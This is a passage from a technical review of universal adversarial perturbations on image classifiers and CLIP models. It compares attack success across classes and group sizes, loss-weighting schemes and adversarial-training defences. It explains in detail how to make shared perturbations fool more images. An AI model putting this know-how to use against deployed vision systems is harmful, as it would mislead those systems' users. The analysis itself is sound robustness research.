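| Perturbation for five classes | Fall in those five | Fall in the other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| With sparing | 48.8 points | 17.3 points |
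| Without sparing | 63.2 points | 53.7 points |

When the attack was not required to spare the other classes, accuracy in the five classes dropped from 65.2% to 2.0%. In the other classes, whose images the search had never used, it dropped from 70.4% to about 17%.

Averaged over all 100 classes, the perturbation lowers accuracy by about 54 points, so the best universal perturbation must lower it by at least that much. The best perturbation for these five classes can lower their accuracy by at most 65.2 points, because that is their accuracy without an attack. The best achievable success therefore falls by at most about 11 points from these five classes to all 100. When the attack must also spare the other classes, success on the same network falls by 14 points between 5 and 20 classes. Most of the decline in the *CD-UAP* experiments therefore probably comes from protecting the other classes,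 although this calculation covers only one group of five.

Benz and colleagues found a similar result with a smaller budget of 8/255. One universal perturbation cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.5% to 6.6%. Some classes kept high accuracy, but an average of 6.6% leaves little room for narrower attacks to do better. They also found that their class-wise perturbations were very effective against other classes.

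The spillover is even larger in the targeted attack. When Benz et al. removed the loss term that limits the effect on other classes, a perturbation computed from one class also sent 98.7% of images from other classes to the chosen label on CIFAR-10, and 74.5% on ImageNet.

They then varied the weight that the search gives to sparing. The table gives the share of test images that received the chosen label.

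| Weight on sparing | CIFAR-10, attacked class | CIFAR-10, other classes | ImageNet, attacked class | ImageNet, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 37.8% | 94.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 28.0% | 94.0% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 15.3% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On ImageNet, the attacker can protect most other images with little loss of attack success up to a weight of 2, but at 10 the attack fails completely. On CIFAR-10, attack success falls more gradually as the weight increases. The success rate of a class-discriminative attack therefore depends on the chosen weight as well as the number of classes.

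The pathology study seems to disagree with these results. Wang and colleagues report that their class-specific perturbations had little effect on other tissue types, even though their loss function had no term to prevent such an effect. Overfitting could explain this. A perturbation that leaves nearly 30% of new patches in its own class correctly classified has partly adapted to the patches it was trained on, and that adaptation is unlikely to carry over to other classes. Too few training images can cause overfitting. In the targeted attack on ImageNet, success on new images rose from 50% with 50 training images per class to 96% with 1,000. A table of results for each class-specific perturbation on every tissue type would show whether the effect on other types is really that small.

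### How much of the decline comes from the search

The 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled VGG16 on 78.3% of ImageNet's held-out images. A later method, which trains a second network to generate the perturbation, reached 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm reached 93.7% when applied to all 1,000 classes. All three used an L∞ budget of 10/255.

An image-specific attack that Gupta and colleagues used as a baseline fooled VGG16 on 99.4% of images with the same budget. Sharing one perturbation among all images therefore seems to lower the fooling rate by 21 points with the 2016 algorithm and by 6 points with the newer one. The baseline comes from a different paper and may not match exactly, but a small mismatch would not change the conclusion that the 2016 algorithm's search caused most of the 21-point gap.

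The choice of loss also makes a difference. On ResNet-152, Zhang and colleagues reached 86.8% with cross-entropy and 90.2% with the loss that stops at zero once an image changes label. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) varies the network's weights and the training data during the search, and reports markedly better results on ImageNet than earlier methods.

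Better search algorithms may help narrow attacks too, but an attack that already succeeds on 99% of images has little room to improve. Better algorithms therefore tend to reduce the drop in success as attacks widen. An experiment that uses an old algorithm can exaggerate this drop, even if it uses the same one at every level.

### Comparing levels across papers

Filling gaps in the evidence by comparing a single-class result from one paper with an all-class result from another can be very misleading. On ImageNet with a budget of 10/255, the class-wise perturbations of Gupta and colleagues have average fooling rates ranging from 34% on ResNet-50 to 52% on VGG-F. The 2016 universal perturbations reached 93.7% on VGG-F with the same budget. Taken at face value, these results suggest that fooling a network on one class is much harder than fooling it on all of them.

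The difference lies in the method. Gupta and colleagues wanted a perturbation that an attacker could compute in seconds, without any search. They remove the non-linear steps from the network, which leaves a linear classifier with one row of weights uᵢ for each class i. The perturbation for class j is then:

vⱼ = ε · sign(average of uᵢ over all other classes − uⱼ)

This direction lowers the score of class j in the simplified network relative to the average score of the other classes. The real network is not linear, so the direction may be far from the best one.

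They also measured how much each simplification lowers the attack's success rate on VGG16. An attack that adapts to every image and aims at the nearest wrong class succeeded on 99.4% of images. Aiming at the average of all other classes lowered this to 96.2%, and replacing the network with its linear version lowered it to 46.0%. That last step also makes the perturbation the same for every image of a class, so the 50-point drop combines the effect of sharing one perturbation with the effect of a crude approximation.

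The fooling rates behind their average also differed greatly between classes. On VGG16, the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. The same classes tended to be hard on ResNet-18, where each class's rate differed from its VGG16 rate by only 11 points on average. A test of only ten of these classes could give a rate far above or below 46%, depending on which ten were chosen.

Comparisons between datasets can mislead even within one paper. With the same kind of network and the same budget, Benz and colleagues found that a universal perturbation reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-100, 20.9% on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% on a set of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was lowest with 100 classes, but it also differed widely between the two sets of ten. A network with 100 labels has more possible wrong answers, and this one was less accurate before the attack. The ImageNet pictures are also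 larger and more detailed than the CIFAR ones.

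## Experiments that raise the number of images sharing one perturbation

As the number of images K that share a perturbation grows, success usually falls on those images and rises on unseen ones as overfitting decreases. If the search for the perturbation is perfect, success on the K images cannot rise on average.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) reports running the 2016 algorithm on 1,000 images from 20 classes, with a target fooling rate of 80%. The run reached only 56%, which the paper attributes to the small number of images. But the algorithm checks its target on the same images it uses to build the perturbation, and a smaller set should make that target easier to reach. The experiment that the paper cites in support measured success on new images, where building the perturbation from a small set does lower success. The shortfall more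 likely came from the search or the network.

### Success on the images used

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) varied K, the number of images sharing one perturbation, from 4 to 20. They randomly divided the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into groups of K, computed one perturbation for each group and tested it on the same group. They then did the same for CIFAR-100. They limited each perturbation to an L∞ norm of 8/255. They attacked networks trained to resist perturbations, because attacks on ordinary networks succeeded too often to show differences between the attack methods.

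The table gives average success on a ResNet18. Plain averaging maximises the mean loss over the group, and the other three methods weight some images more than others.

| Dataset and method | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 12 | K = 16 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 37.5% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10, min-max | 50.1% | 33.7% | 20.5% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10, multi-objective | 43.8% | 35.9% | 31.4% | 28.8% | 26.8% |
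| CIFAR-10, task-oriented | 48.0% | 39.3% | 35.0% | 31.8% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, plain averaging | 65.4% | 59.0% | 55.3% | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100, min-max | 74.7% | 62.3% | 52.1% | 45.3% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-100, multi-objective | 69.4% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-100, task-oriented | 72.7% | 68.1% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 54.1% |

Success falls at every step in every row, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the method. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging loses 13 points between K = 4 and K = 20, while min-max loses 35. A study that used only min-max would greatly overstate how much success falls when images share a perturbation.

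The success rates probably include images that the network misclassified before any attack. Bui and colleagues define success as a changed label, but at K = 20 their min-max rates are only 0.5 to 3.4 points above the network's ordinary error rate, on all three networks and both datasets they tested. Min-max therefore achieves almost nothing at K = 20. For ResNet18, the ordinary error rate is 13.5% on CIFAR-10 and 40.4% on CIFAR-100.

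Subtracting these errors makes the results on the two datasets much more similar. An image-specific attack adds 44 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 41 on CIFAR-100. The task-oriented method adds 34 and 32 points at K = 4, and 17 and 14 at K = 20. Sharing a perturbation among 20 images thus removes nearly two-thirds of the attack's effect on either dataset. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the added error falls more slowly as K grows, much as in the linear illustration, but 20 images are too few to show where it would level off.

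The best method depends on the model and on K. On ResNet18, min-max does best at K = 4 and the task-oriented method does best from K = 8. On an EfficientNet trained on CIFAR-10, plain averaging beats the task-oriented method from K = 8 onwards, with 33.5% against 30.4% at K = 20.

### Fooling every image in the group

Average success counts each image separately. A stricter criterion counts a group as a success only if the perturbation fools every image in it. If a perturbation has a 90% chance of fooling each of 20 images, and the successes are independent, it has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of fooling all 20.

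Independence is unrealistic because the 20 images share one perturbation. A strong perturbation is likely to fool many of them, but changing it to fool one image may stop it from fooling another. An average of 90% is compatible with any every-image rate from 0% to 90%. The rate is 0% if the perturbation misses exactly two images in each group, and 90% if it fools every image in nine groups out of ten and no images in the tenth.

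*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports both criteria for ordinary networks, again with random groups of test images. Bui and colleagues later used its min-max attack for comparison. The table shows the paper's results for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, beside the every-image rate expected from each average if images were fooled independently.

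| Method | K | Average success | Every image fooled | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2 | 90.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| Plain averaging | 5 | 88.7% | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| Plain averaging | 10 | 85.9% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| Min-max | 2 | 92.4% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Min-max | 5 | 89.0% | 63.3% | 55.7% |
| Min-max | 10 | 79.1% | 30.8% | 9.6% |

With plain averaging, average success falls by only 5 points between K = 2 and K = 10, but the every-image rate falls by 60 points. Most of that larger fall comes from requiring one perturbation to fool more images at once. If the average had stayed at 90.8% and successes were independent, the every-image rate would still have fallen to 38% at K = 10.

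Plain averaging matches independence surprisingly closely, perhaps because the two kinds of dependence roughly cancel out. This isn't a general rule, because min-max fools three times as many complete groups at K = 10 as independence predicts. The mismatch is much larger for a LeNet on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Plain averaging fooled only 30.3% of images there at K = 10, so independence predicts practically no complete successes among 1,000 groups, but the attack fooled every image in 43 of them. The search evidently found a perturbation that worked on every image in some groups and on very few in most others.

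In Bui and colleagues' experiment, the every-image rate was mostly zero, so they reported only averages. This is largely because many images resisted even a perturbation made for them alone. On CIFAR-10, the image-specific attack left 42% of images correctly classified by their ResNet18, and a shared perturbation is unlikely to fool an image that resists its own. The every-image rate is therefore unlikely to exceed the chance that a random group contains no such image, which is about 11% for K = 4, 1.3% for K = 8 and 0.002% for K = 20. This calculation assumes independence, which is reasonable because whether an image resists its own attack doesn't depend on the rest of its group. A stronger image-specific attack would raise these limits, though probably not enough to make complete success common at K = 20.

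### How images compete for one perturbation

Each image's loss pushes the perturbation in a different direction, and ordinary cross-entropy loss gives the most weight to images that the attack has already fooled. If the network gives the correct class probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p. The slope is only 0.001 for an image classified correctly with p = 0.999, but rises to 0.999 once the attack has driven p down to 0.001. The search can therefore keep raising the average loss by lowering p further on an image it has already fooled, while hardly responding to images it has yet to fool.

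Bui and colleagues measured a similar imbalance with Carlini and Wagner's loss. In each of two groups of eight CIFAR-10 images, the perturbation had fooled three images. The gradients for those six images had lengths between 9.7 and 15.9. For the other ten, the longest gradient was 1.27 and several were below 0.0001.

Mummadi and colleagues cap each image's loss at 1.6, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing p below 0.2. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) sets the cap at 9, which corresponds to p = 0.0001. On ImageNet, an attack on the Inception-V3 network did better with this cap than without one. But a cap of 9 is loose enough that a few confident mistakes can still dominate the total loss of a small group, since one image at the cap adds as much as between five and six images at p = 0.2.

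Capping each image's loss stops that image from influencing the perturbation once the model is fooled on it, but does not increase the influence of the other images. The remaining methods change how much weight each image gets.

**Min-max weights.** Wang and colleagues give each image a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Their attack alternates between changing the perturbation to increase the weighted loss and shifting weight towards the images with the lowest loss. Written for an attacker who wants high losses, the problem is:

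max over v, min over w of Σ wᵢLᵢ(v) + (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖²

Here Lᵢ(v) is the loss on image i under the shared perturbation v. Without the last term, all the weight would go to the hardest image. γ controls how strongly that term pulls the weights towards equality, and a very large γ gives plain averaging.

The extra weight helps the perturbation fool every image in a group, but sometimes lowers average success. For VGG16 at K = 10, the every-image rate rises by 8 points and average success falls by 7. Another small network gained on both measures, with average success rising from 72.0% to 82.9% and the every-image rate from 8.9% to 25.1%. The weights also show which images are hard to fool. In the MNIST experiments, large weights went to clearly drawn digits, such as bold ones.

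The min-max strategy is less suitable when a group contains an image that no perturbation within the budget can fool, because the attack then concentrates on that image and neglects the ones it could fool. Larger groups are more likely to contain such an image, which probably explains why min-max's success rate drops sharply as K grows in Bui and colleagues' experiment.

Multi-objective methods treat each image's loss as a separate goal. At each step, the version that Bui and colleagues started from chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the images' gradients as short as possible. Suppose two images have perpendicular gradients of lengths 3 and 1. The method gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so a small step along the average gradient raises both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the first loss would rise nine times as fast as the second.

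The task-oriented version adds a penalty for putting weight on images that the perturbation already fools. This shifts weight to the other images but leaves some on the fooled ones, so that later steps are less likely to undo those successes. The task-oriented version beat the basic method at every K on ResNet18, by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10. It takes about three times as long per image as plain averaging at K = 20.

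Reweighting helps an unfooled image only if its gradient is not too small. In one of the two groups above, the unfooled image had a gradient of 1.27, and the basic multi-objective method gave it seven times the weight of a fooled image, which made their influence on the perturbation comparable. Another unfooled image had a gradient of 0.00003, which was too small for any reasonable weight to offset.

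Competition can also occur between successive batches. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the common practice of using only the gradient's sign makes this worse. If one batch gives a pixel a gradient of −0.01 and the next gives it 1.00, the two steps have equal size and opposite signs, so they cancel, even though the combined gradient strongly favours raising the pixel. Larger batches reduce the problem, but Liu and colleagues found that very large ones produced perturbations that worked less well on new images. Their method explores with small batches, adds up the gradients and takes the sign of the total once.

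### Success on unseen images

In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' attack on GoogLeNet, success on ImageNet's validation set rose from just over 30% with 500 images to 78.9% with 10,000. Others have read intermediate values off the curve in the attack paper. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports a rate of at least 50% with around 2,000 images, and Khrulkov and Oseledets report 60% with roughly 3,000.

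The fooling rate rose even more steeply for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 images. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), perturbations learned from 50 images fooled a ResNet-101 on 17.1% of validation images. The rate was 80.2% when the perturbations were learned from 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set.

Shafahi and colleagues found that attacks on Inception-V3 became much stronger once the number of training images exceeded 1,000, the number of classes in ImageNet. They ran 100 passes over a set of 500 images but only ten over their largest sets, so a shorter search can't explain the weak results from small sets.

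Yet an attack does not always need thousands of images, or one from every class. Khrulkov and Oseledets's singular vectors reached 56% on VGG-19 with only 16 images, whereas in their own test of the 2016 algorithm, 128 images gave a rate of only about 20%. Several other methods also do well with small sets:

| Source | Images used | Success on unseen images | Difference from the 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
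| *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) | 32 | over 50% on VGG16 | up to twice the usual L2 budget, but access only to predicted labels |
| *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) | 500 | over 60% | also shifts parts of the image |
| *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* | 1,000 | about 80% | also shifts parts of the image |

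Some of these attacks' success comes from their extra freedom. The attack that also shifts parts of the image needed 1,000 images to reach about 80%, while the version that only adds a pattern needed 4,000. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement over the 2016 curve comes from better generalisation.

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) varied the training-set size on ResNet-50, both for attacks that adjust a perturbation directly and for attacks that train a generator. The amount of data made little difference to either, even with as few as 100 images, which cover at most a tenth of ImageNet's classes. The same was true of a targeted attack towards "grey owl". The steep rise in success with more images that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found on ImageNet is therefore partly due to their algorithm, and the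 number of images needed for a given success rate depends on the attack as well as the dataset.

Newer methods are also designed to make a limited set of images work like a more varied one. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* shifts each training image slightly before every update to find a nearby version on which the perturbation is less effective, then trains the perturbation on that version.

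At large K, a shared perturbation can fool unseen images almost as often as an image-specific attack does. Using 10,000 images and a budget of 10/255, Liu and colleagues fooled VGG16 on 98.4% of validation images, a percentage point below the image-specific baseline from Gupta and colleagues. Ordinary networks are so easy to fool at this budget that the fooling rate hides most of the drop in success caused by sharing a perturbation. In Bui and colleagues' resistant networks, the drop is visible with only four images per group.

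A perturbation made from many images should fool new images about as often as it fools the ones used to make it. Shafahi and colleagues used 5,000 images to attack VGG16, which reduced its accuracy to 23.1% on training images and 22.5% on validation images. These figures slightly understate the gap because VGG16 was originally more accurate on the training images. The attack removed 72% of its original accuracy on training images and 68% on validation images.

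Wang et al. and Bui et al. tested each perturbation only on the group of images used to make it, while most ImageNet experiments report success only on new images. Measuring both success rates with the same network, budget and search method, as the number of images sharing a perturbation (K) rises from 1 to several thousand, would show the K at which the two rates meet.

### Results from small test batches

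A small batch of images can easily create an apparent trend, as in one recent attack. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) evolves a population of 50 perturbations against GoogLeNet by combining and randomly altering the best ones. It scores each perturbation on a batch of 64 ImageNet images and replaces the batch every four generations to limit overfitting. Replacing it every generation made the scores too noisy for steady progress.

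They report that the misclassification rate rose from 0.5156 to 0.5469 over 64 generations, which they describe as an increase in effectiveness. On a batch of 64, these rates correspond to 33 and 35 images. With so few images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a difference of two images is almost no evidence of improvement. The batches also changed during the run, so the later one may have contained images that were easier to misclassify. GoogLeNet misclassifies about 30% of ImageNet images without an attack, which would account for around 19 of the 64.

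In the same paper, GoogLeNet's accuracy after the attack is 40.6%, an error rate of 59.4%. That is nearly 5 points higher than the final batch's rate, but the choice of images could easily explain the difference. The evidence that the perturbation became smaller is much stronger, since its L2 norm fell from about 110 to 40, and measuring the norm doesn't require sampling images. The paper acknowledges that its batches are small and don't cover all the classes, and suggests averaging the score over several batches.

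The every-image criterion needs even more data because each group of K images gives only one result, so 10,000 test images give 1,000 results when K = 10. In Wang and colleagues' 2019 experiment on a CIFAR-10 GoogLeNet, plain averaging fooled every image in four groups, and min-max did so in 24. The paper lists this as a 600% improvement, but it should be 500%. The difference is probably not due to chance, but the percentage is very unstable, since two more successes for plain averaging would have reduced it to 300%.

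## How adversarial training changes the decline

Adversarial training teaches a network to label perturbed images correctly. At a fixed limit on perturbation size, it weakens universal attacks, which apply one perturbation to every image, far more than image-specific ones. Success therefore falls much more steeply from image-specific to universal attacks. The change is smaller when measured by the perturbation size each attack needs, and it depends on the kind of adversarial training.

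### Training on shared perturbations

Ordinary adversarial training repeats three steps for each batch of images:

1. Search for a perturbation of each image that raises the network's loss. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps along the sign of the gradient and trims the result to the budget after each one.
2. Add each perturbation to its image.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and often on clean ones too.

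Mummadi and colleagues write the goal as minimising a weighted sum:

σ · adversarial risk + (1 − σ) · expected risk

A higher σ favours robustness over accuracy on clean images.

Training a network on universal perturbations could help it resist universal attacks, but computing a new perturbation for every batch is too slow. Some earlier defences used perturbations computed in advance, but Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that this helped only slightly, because the perturbations don't change as the network learns.

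Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training is a compromise that trains a model by applying each perturbation to a group of s images. On CIFAR-10, it took 189 seconds per pass through the training images, the same as ordinary adversarial training, while two earlier defences took more than 3,000 seconds.

The undefended network had a clean accuracy of 93.25%, and a universal perturbation needed a budget of 14.9 to cause 75% error on it. Training with groups of 64 raised this budget to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 at an accuracy of about 90%. For each group size, the table shows the most robust network within half a percentage point of each clean accuracy.

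| Clean accuracy | s = 1 (ordinary) | s = 8 | s = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 92% | 31.6 | 29.9 | 38.1 |
| about 90% | 38.1 | 37.1 | 44.1 |
| about 84% | 45.8 | 45.8 | 51.1 |

Ordinary adversarial training is surprisingly effective, more than doubling the undefended network's perturbation budget at 92% accuracy. Training with perturbations shared across groups of 64 inputs adds another five or six brightness steps, while groups of eight add nothing.

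Ordinary adversarial training works against universal perturbations because it lowers adversarial risk, which universal risk cannot exceed. But it also protects the network from many perturbations that no universal attacker could use, and this extra protection reduces accuracy.

Mummadi and colleagues tried 36 combinations of training budget and σ for each group size. In all 36, fooling the network took a larger universal budget after ordinary training than after training with groups of 64, but ordinary training also left the network less accurate on clean images. With a training budget of 8 and σ = 0.9, for example, ordinary training reached a universal budget of 50.6 at 83.0% accuracy, and groups of 64 reached 32.9 at 91.4%. Sharing perturbations reduces the accuracy lost in training, which lets the defender train with larger perturbations, though it doesn't make training more protective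 at a given budget.

Xu and Singh found a similar drop in clean accuracy in certified training, which lowers a provable upper bound on the loss rather than the loss found by an attack. Their method trains each image on small regions around the perturbations computed for the other images in its batch. When they added the image's own perturbation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while guaranteed accuracy under universal attack rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%.

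On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Mummadi and colleagues compared ordinary training with training in which groups of 32 images shared one perturbation. Sharing raised the perturbation budget an attack needed from 8.4 to 15.0 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 when accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. One network with ordinary training came close, with a budget of 23.9 at 71.8% accuracy.

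### One running perturbation, or one per class

Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training keeps a single perturbation throughout training instead of computing a new one for each batch. It alternates between updating the weights to lower the loss on perturbed images and moving the perturbation one step to raise that loss. This takes twice as much computation as normal training. A faster version computes both updates from the same gradient calculation and adds almost no computation to normal training.

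Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes so gradually can keep up with the network's weights. It kept up well enough to help on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under a universal attack with a budget of 8/255 rose from 9.2% without a defence to 91.8% with the full method and 86.1% with the version that needs less computation. The gap between the two methods was larger on ImageNet, with a budget of 10/255. There, an AlexNet, an early image network, kept 3.9% accuracy without a defence, 42.0% with the full method and 28.3% with the other version.

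Universal adversarial training with a single running perturbation protects some classes better than others. On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues found that birds, cats, deer and dogs remained relatively easy to attack. They therefore keep one running perturbation for each class and apply it to that class's training images. The table shows how much accuracy a universal attack removes under each method, using their own implementations of both.

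| Data and network | Single perturbation | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.2 points | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 4.6 points | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 4.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 9.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes, Wide-ResNet | 7.7 points | 0.6 points |

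The class-wise method loses less accuracy in every row, but its advantage is small on CIFAR-100. This may be because with 100 classes, each batch has few images for each perturbation. The class-wise method's clean accuracy is about the same as the other method's or slightly higher, except on the two ResNet-18s with ten classes, where it is slightly lower.

All these figures come from attacks that use a single perturbation across all classes. Benz and colleagues do not report how the defended networks perform against class-wise attacks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training changes how much success falls when a perturbation must fool inputs from all classes instead of one.

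### Robustness to one attack without the other

Shafahi and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks against universal and image-specific attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attack.

| Training | No attack | Universal attack | Image-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Image-specific perturbations | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
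| Universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

At this budget, the universal attack removes 90% as much accuracy as the image-specific one against the normal network, but only 2% or 3% as much after either kind of adversarial training. In the adversarially trained networks of Bui and colleagues, sharing a perturbation among 20 images reduced the attack's effect by nearly two-thirds.

The method used to update the universal perturbation during training can also change a network's resistance to image-specific attacks while barely affecting its resistance to universal ones. When Shafahi and colleagues used ADAM, a common optimiser, instead of steps along the gradient's sign, accuracy under universal attack stayed almost the same, at 91.6%, but accuracy under image-specific attack fell from 17.2% to 2.6%.

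The comparison at 8/255 exaggerates how much training changes the gap, because both attacks almost always succeed on the normal network. It is better to compare the budgets the attacks need to succeed. Mummadi and colleagues measured these budgets for a network that labels every pixel in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. An attack succeeded if the network's labels matched one fixed target scene on at least 95% of the pixels.

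They compared two defended networks with similar accuracy on clean images.

| Training | Budget for a universal attack | Budget for an image-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.9 | about 2.8 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | 111.7 | 5.9 |

(The undefended image-specific figure follows from their remark that ordinary training raised it fourfold.)

Without a defence, the universal attack needs about seven times the perturbation budget of the image-specific attack. The ratio is about six after ordinary adversarial training and 19 after shared adversarial training. By this measure, ordinary adversarial training makes both attacks harder in roughly equal proportion, and only shared adversarial training widens the gap.

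To reach similar clean accuracy with the two defences, Mummadi and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 for ordinary perturbations and 30 for perturbations shared by groups of five images. The comparison therefore shows how much protection each defence gives for a similar loss of clean accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of group size. The results fit their explanation that shared training mainly protects against attacks that add structure to an image, while image-specific attacks can also erase existing structure.

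A budget of 111.7 is nearly half the brightness range, and the perturbation shows clear patterns of the target scene, so the attack is no longer inconspicuous. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations for some of the most robust networks hide the picture so completely that a person could not classify it either. Misclassifying such an image is hardly a weakness of the network.

### Why the budgets are upper bounds

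All the budgets from Mummadi and colleagues are upper bounds, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation that succeeds.

In these results, the search seems to have worked better on some networks than on others. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the measured universal budget was 55.8 for a training budget of 18, 93.3 for 22 and 63.8 for 26. The network trained at 22 may be more robust, but an attack that got stuck would produce the same jump. The ImageNet bounds may be looser still, since the search there took 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

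The ranking of the defences is more reliable than the budgets. When Mummadi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the 2016 algorithm at a fixed budget of 20, groups of 64 again gave the best combination of accuracy and robustness. Newer attacks could lower the bounds. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* reports stronger attacks than earlier methods on all five ImageNet networks it tested with full access, including a gain of over two percentage points on GoogLeNet.

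Formal guarantees put a lower bound on accuracy under universal attack, but this bound can be far below the accuracy measured under actual attacks. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xu and Singh could guarantee an accuracy of only 0.0% after PGD training, 0.87% after universal adversarial training and 1.51% after the class-wise version. The class-wise network of Benz and colleagues kept 94.8% accuracy under attack. A low guarantee does not show that any perturbation can reduce accuracy that far. Xu and Singh's own training method raised the guarantee to 39.88%, but with a clean accuracy of only 63.12%.

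### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences still protect well against universal attacks, and training against image-specific attacks still greatly reduces accuracy. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* builds on the observation that a universal perturbation makes activity in a network's later layers concentrate on a few features. The method perturbs clean images, one at a time, to produce the same concentration, then fine-tunes the network to label them correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training data. The table compares it with other kinds of fine-tuning and training, averaged over six or seven networks. Before any defence, targeted universal attacks succeeded on 79.4% of images.

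| Defence | Universal attack success | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic training | 2.8% | −2 points |
| PGD, untargeted | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| PGD, attacker's target known | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| Ten precomputed universal perturbations | 22.3% | 0 points |
| TRADES, an image-specific method | 2.2% | −11.0 points |

The PGD rows come from brief fine-tuning with little data, so they don't contradict the strong results of full PGD training on CIFAR-10. Democratic training appears to give almost the same protection as TRADES while losing much less accuracy. But the paper's main text describes computing perturbations for the original networks and does not say whether new ones were computed after the repair. An attacker who knows about the defence would compute new ones, so the 2.8% figure may be too optimistic.

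Vision-language models give similar results. CLIP, a widely used one, classifies an image by finding the text description that matches it best. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations on one set of CLIP models and tested them on others. With an L∞ budget of 12/255, the smallest version of the attack had an average success rate of 69.2% on ordinary models. Universal perturbations with the same budget succeeded on only 13.4% of images for FARE and 6.6% for TeCoA, even though these two models were adversarially fine-tuned with perturbations of at most 2/255.

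This protection depends on the kind of perturbation. When Huang and colleagues penalised the L2 norm instead of setting an L∞ limit, success rose to 58.3% on FARE and 27.0% on TeCoA. A universal patch, which covers part of the image with arbitrary content, succeeded about 96% of the time on both, as it did on ordinary models.

A targeted attack leads to the same conclusion about L∞-style training on ImageNet. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) builds universal perturbations with CLIP and applies them to other networks. On a robust network with 78.0% clean accuracy, the target label ranked first for 5.9% of images and in the top five for 20.3%. These rates are low, but random guessing among the 1,000 labels would give 0.1% and 0.5%.

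Image-specific attacks probably remain much stronger against such models. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack reduced ImageNet accuracy from 34.9% to 18.9% for TeCoA and from 48.8% to 14.0% for FARE. The attack was probably image-specific, as is usual in tests of these defences, and it did far more damage than the universal perturbations of Huang and colleagues, which succeeded on 3.0% and 5.9% of ImageNet images. However, Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations without access to the defended models, and the models and perturbation budgets may also differ.

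The recent results are therefore consistent with the gap that Shafahi et al. and Mummadi et al. measured, but they don't test it directly. A direct test would have to run both attacks on the same defended vision-language model, with equal budgets and full access to its weights.

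## What the perturbations contain at each level and whether they transfer to other models

As more images share a targeted perturbation, the perturbation begins to show shapes a person can recognise, but a new network trained on such perturbations learns less about real images. The results on transfer, meaning success on a model other than the one attacked, seem to conflict. Perturbations made for more classes transferred better in speech, but universal perturbations for images transferred worse than image-specific ones.

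### Training a network on perturbations alone

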